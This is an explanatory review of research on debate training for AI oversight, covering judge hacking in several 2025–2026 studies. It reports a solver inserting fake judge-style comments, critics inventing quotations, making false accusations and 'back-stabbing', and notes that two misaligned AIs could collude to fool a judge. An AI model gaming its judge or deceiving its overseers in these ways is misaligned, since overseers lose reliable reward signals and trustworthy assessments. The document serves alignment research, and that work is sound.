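MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*))

Here *TP* is the number of right answers the judge approves, *FN* the right answers it rejects, *TN* the wrong answers it rejects and *FP* the wrong answers it approves. Suppose 75 of 100 answers are right, and the judge approves 70 of those and 10 of the 25 wrong ones. Its accuracy is 85% and its MCC is 0.58. If the solver's wrong answers become more persuasive and the judge approves 20 of the 25, accuracy falls only to 75%, which is what a judge would score by approving everything. The MCC falls to 0.19, which shows the problem much more clearly.

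### Staying near the peak

| Basis of the solver's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Model judge, solution only | 72.6% | Fell |
| Model judge, solution and critique | 74.7% | Stayed near the peak |
| True answers | 77.3% | Levelled off |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training on the unaided judge's verdicts and training on the true answers, but that gain is only two points. It also comes from just three runs without a critic, four with one, and one with true answers. The researchers calculated a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

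Staying near the peak matters more, because a developer can find the peak only by checking the solver's answers against the true ones. A developer who had the true answers could use them as the reward, without a judge. Otherwise, the developer sees only the reward. In the runs without a critic, the reward kept rising after accuracy had begun to fall, so a developer would have no reason to stop training. In the runs with a critic, training for too long did little damage.

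Without a critic, the solver learned crude tricks, inserting comments written as if by the judge or the critic. The rate of such comments reached about 90% when training was 30% complete and almost 100% by the time it was 60% complete. Over the same training, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the solver didn't learn these tricks, though it still took mathematical shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

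A trick of this kind works on any problem, while a mathematical technique works only on some, which may be why training on a fifth of the problems sped up the hacking. The researchers found that learning to convince the judge carried over to new problems more easily than learning to solve them, so training on even a few problems where the judge is easy to fool could lead a model to fool it on many others.

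### Why the critic needed a word limit

In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques. The judge was biased towards long text, so the critic soon won on almost every problem. The solver's accuracy then collapsed, as the researchers explain in their post on *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. The solver could learn little from the verdicts when it lost whether or not it was right. The researchers think judge hacking by the critic is the default result of training with debate, at least with current models and rules, unless something restrains the players.

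They prevented the collapse by penalizing critiques that exceeded a word limit. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all worked and led to similar accuracy. The critic's style did not improve much. It used bold type and capital letters and insisted that solutions contained a catastrophic flaw. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was right, but later it rarely did, even when instructed to act as an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, because training rewarded it for opposing them.

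The limit also restricts good critiques. A critic can point out a wrong sign in a few words, but it may need a page to show that an early assumption fails in a special case that matters much later. The researchers warn that a judge may miss subtle flaws if the critic has no room to explain them. The experiment used problems with short final answers that software could check, and the judge ruled only on those answers, so the results provide little evidence about tasks where a good objection takes several paragraphs.

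The DeepMind researchers accept that their critic may lie, because after training they keep only the solver's first answer. In critique assistance, however, human raters read the critiques and need them to be true. A critic that objects to nearly every solution also gives raters almost no information about which solutions are wrong. A company would therefore need to train its raters' assistant differently, even if this kind of critic produced a better solver.

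Training a critic to persuade the judge of the truth was difficult. In a separate test, the researchers held the solver fixed and used the true answers to reward the critic. A critic rewarded for classifying solutions as right or wrong learned to do so reasonably well, but one rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict improved only slowly. The researchers suspect that the judge was too inconsistent to give a clear signal, or too resistant to changing its initial judgment.

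### A weaker judge, and players told to mislead

The researchers also handicapped the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The solver then exploited it faster. Adding a critic helped, but this judge was easy to sway, and the critic began making up quotations from the solution and falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem. When the solver could reply to the critique, its accuracy rose almost to the level reached with the normal judge and no rebuttal. The solver's replies were also full of capitals and accusations, but the judge focused more on the mathematics when it had read both sides. Adding a rebuttal did not help with the normal judge.

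In another test, the instructions told the solver to give a wrong final answer. At first it obeyed, making inexplicable leaps in its reasoning, and it sometimes revealed the instruction in remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Training then raised its accuracy to about the usual peak, both with and without a critic. The researchers think solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a wrong answer. As in the main experiment, the judge's verdicts remained more reliable when there was a critic.

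With the handicapped judge, the researchers also told the critic to push the judge towards the wrong verdict. The solver's peak accuracy was again about normal, but training did not stop the critic from inventing errors that the judge believed, because a false accusation that convinced the judge earned the same reward as a true one.

The researchers say this is a mild test of deception. The solver lost reward as long as it followed the instruction, but a model with a hidden goal might accept a lower reward to protect that goal. The researchers also concede that two AIs that were already misaligned could easily cooperate to fool the judge. They hope to avoid this by starting debate training before a model has any such tendency.

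### Better answers, worse verdicts

In a smaller experiment, the critic hacked the judge even though the solver improved. In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) trained an open model, Qwen3-30B, as both solver and critic on competition mathematics. The judge was either the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen3-30B as it was before this training. The solver's accuracy on new problems rose in every run. With the weak Llama judge, debate did better than training on verdicts without a critic and worse than training on the true answers, as the researchers had expected.

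But the judges increasingly rejected right answers. In a version where the critic spoke twice, the weak judge got dramatically worse after the first 50 training steps. The critic had learned to call every solution incomplete, in harsh and emotive language. It had also learned to "back-stab", as the researchers call it, by agreeing with the solution in its first speech and condemning it in its last, when the solver could no longer answer. The stronger judge worsened more slowly.

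The solver could keep improving because its training compared several attempts at the same problem. Suppose that half the attempts are right, and the judge approves 90% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones. The average reward is 0.7, so right attempts score 0.2 above average and wrong ones 0.2 below. If a harsh critic cuts approval to 45% and 5%, the average falls to 0.25, but these differences stay the same. The solver therefore gets the same push towards right answers, even though the judge now rejects most right attempts.

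A judge that is too harsh is therefore less dangerous in this kind of training than one that is too easily convinced, provided that it still favours right answers. The harsh judge's verdicts would be useless for other purposes, such as deciding which answers to release. If the critic became persuasive enough to get right and wrong answers rejected equally often, training would no longer favour right answers. This is probably what happened in DeepMind's runs without a word limit.

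Wells and colleagues used a single random seed for each condition and put more work into the instructions for debate than into those for the comparison, so the gain in accuracy is tentative. The DeepMind team also notes that Qwen could already solve most of these problems, which left less room to improve. The evidence of judge hacking is more convincing, because the hacking appeared with both judges and in the transcripts. Several differences could explain why DeepMind's judge held up better, including that each text in Wells and colleagues' debates could run to 768 tokens, several times the longest critique DeepMind allowed. Wells and colleagues blame the rules, which gave the critic the last word and no reason to be honest. They suggest penalizing a critique that the solver can show to be spurious, or having both sides make final statements at the same time.

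### Does the critic have to learn too?

A fixed critic could not learn such tricks. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026) tested how much is lost without a trained critic, using selection as a low-compute substitute for training. For each of 28 problems in coding, formal proof and visual puzzles, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, or about 52,500 texts per problem. After each exchange, a weaker model judged how likely the solution was to be right.

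The researchers imitated training by picking the texts that did best with the judge. If a solution ranks *k*th from the bottom among *N* by the judge's score, the probability that it comes out best in *n* random draws is

(*k*/*N*)ⁿ − ((*k* − 1)/*N*)ⁿ

With 50 solutions, the judge's favourite has a 2% chance of being selected when *n* is 1 and an 18% chance when *n* is 10, so a larger *n* represents a solver with more training. Reversing the ranking in the same formula gives a critic that picks the most damaging of several critiques.

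On the coding problems, selecting solutions that pleased an unaided judge lowered accuracy. Adding an ordinary critic prevented this. Picking the most damaging critiques instead of random ones made almost no difference to accuracy on any of the three kinds of problem, though the uncertainty was large enough to hide a small benefit or harm. A rebuttal improved accuracy on coding and puzzles but reduced it on formal proofs, where letting the solver reason at greater length worked better than debate.

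In DeepMind's preliminary runs, by contrast, training a solver against a fixed critic gave results no better than using no critic at all. The two findings may be compatible. Selection can only choose among texts that a model would already write, one problem at a time, so Arcadia Alignment's solver couldn't develop a general method of beating its critic, as a solver in a long training run can. Arcadia's critics were also weaker than they might have been, because they couldn't reason before writing. They often raised several false objections before the real one, which gave the judge reason to doubt them.

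### When the judge learns as well

Another way to resist hacking is to train the judge. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* (2026) tested this in a toy version of the image experiment from the original debate proposal. The judge was a small neural network that saw only 4 of the 36 squares in a picture. An adviser that saw the whole picture labeled it and revealed squares to support that label. In debate, an opponent chose half of the revealed squares.

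With a fixed judge, an adviser that searched harder for convincing squares chose worse labels on all six sets of pictures. In debate, the labels stayed about as accurate however hard the two sides searched. With the strongest search, debate did 4.8% to 22.9% better than the single adviser. But it never did more than 2.9% better than an adviser that picked squares at random, so the opponent mainly kept the labels from getting worse and did little to improve them.

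Training the judge on the kind of evidence that advisers select removed most of debate's advantage. On handwritten digits, a judge that saw only the squares reached 95.8% accuracy with a single adviser and at most 92.3% with debate, because it had learned to account for how an adviser picks evidence. Human raters are more like the fixed judge, because they seldom find out which of their verdicts were wrong. An opposing adviser may therefore help them more than it helps a judge that can keep learning.

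### Which human errors would training find?

The DeepMind researchers expect models to do the judging in future training too, since a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens. People would design the rules of the debate and audit the results. Human errors could still enter through the verdicts that developers use to train judge models. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, lists possible sources of these errors in its *Cognitive Science* research agenda, including limited attention, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots. Training can teach models to exploit any mistake that people make consistently, such as being swayed by the misleading rhetoric that Liu and colleagues tested.

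In *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*, Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) argue that systematic human errors could let dishonest debaters win. Their argument, which *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* summarizes, is about debates that split a question into smaller claims until a person can judge one of them. A debater trained to win will steer towards the claim the person judges worst, among those it can reach, so the person's accuracy on that claim is what matters and their average accuracy can be very misleading.

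One proposed defence is to use a jury. In an invented example, each juror misjudges 10% of claims, the jurors' errors are unrelated, and the majority decides. A dishonest debater can steer the dispute to any of 50 claims and predict the verdict on each.

| Human judges | Chance of a wrong verdict on a random claim | Chance that at least one of 50 claims gets a wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 10% | 99% |
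| Jury of three | 2.8% | 76% |
| Jury of seven | 0.3% | 13% |

A jury of three looks reliable on a random claim but offers little protection against a debater who can search for claims that fool it. Seven jurors do much better, but only because their errors are unrelated, which is why Voudouris and colleagues put their hope in diverse juries.

UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) instead looks for a partial remedy in the design of the debate. Designers can choose whether to include counterarguments, when to consult people and how to train the judges. These choices could matter as much as the number of jurors, because they determine which claims a debater can present to the jurors.

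The panels of human judges described earlier are only a limited test of the jury proposal, because the debaters argued for assigned claims and couldn't look for a claim that most of the jury would get wrong.
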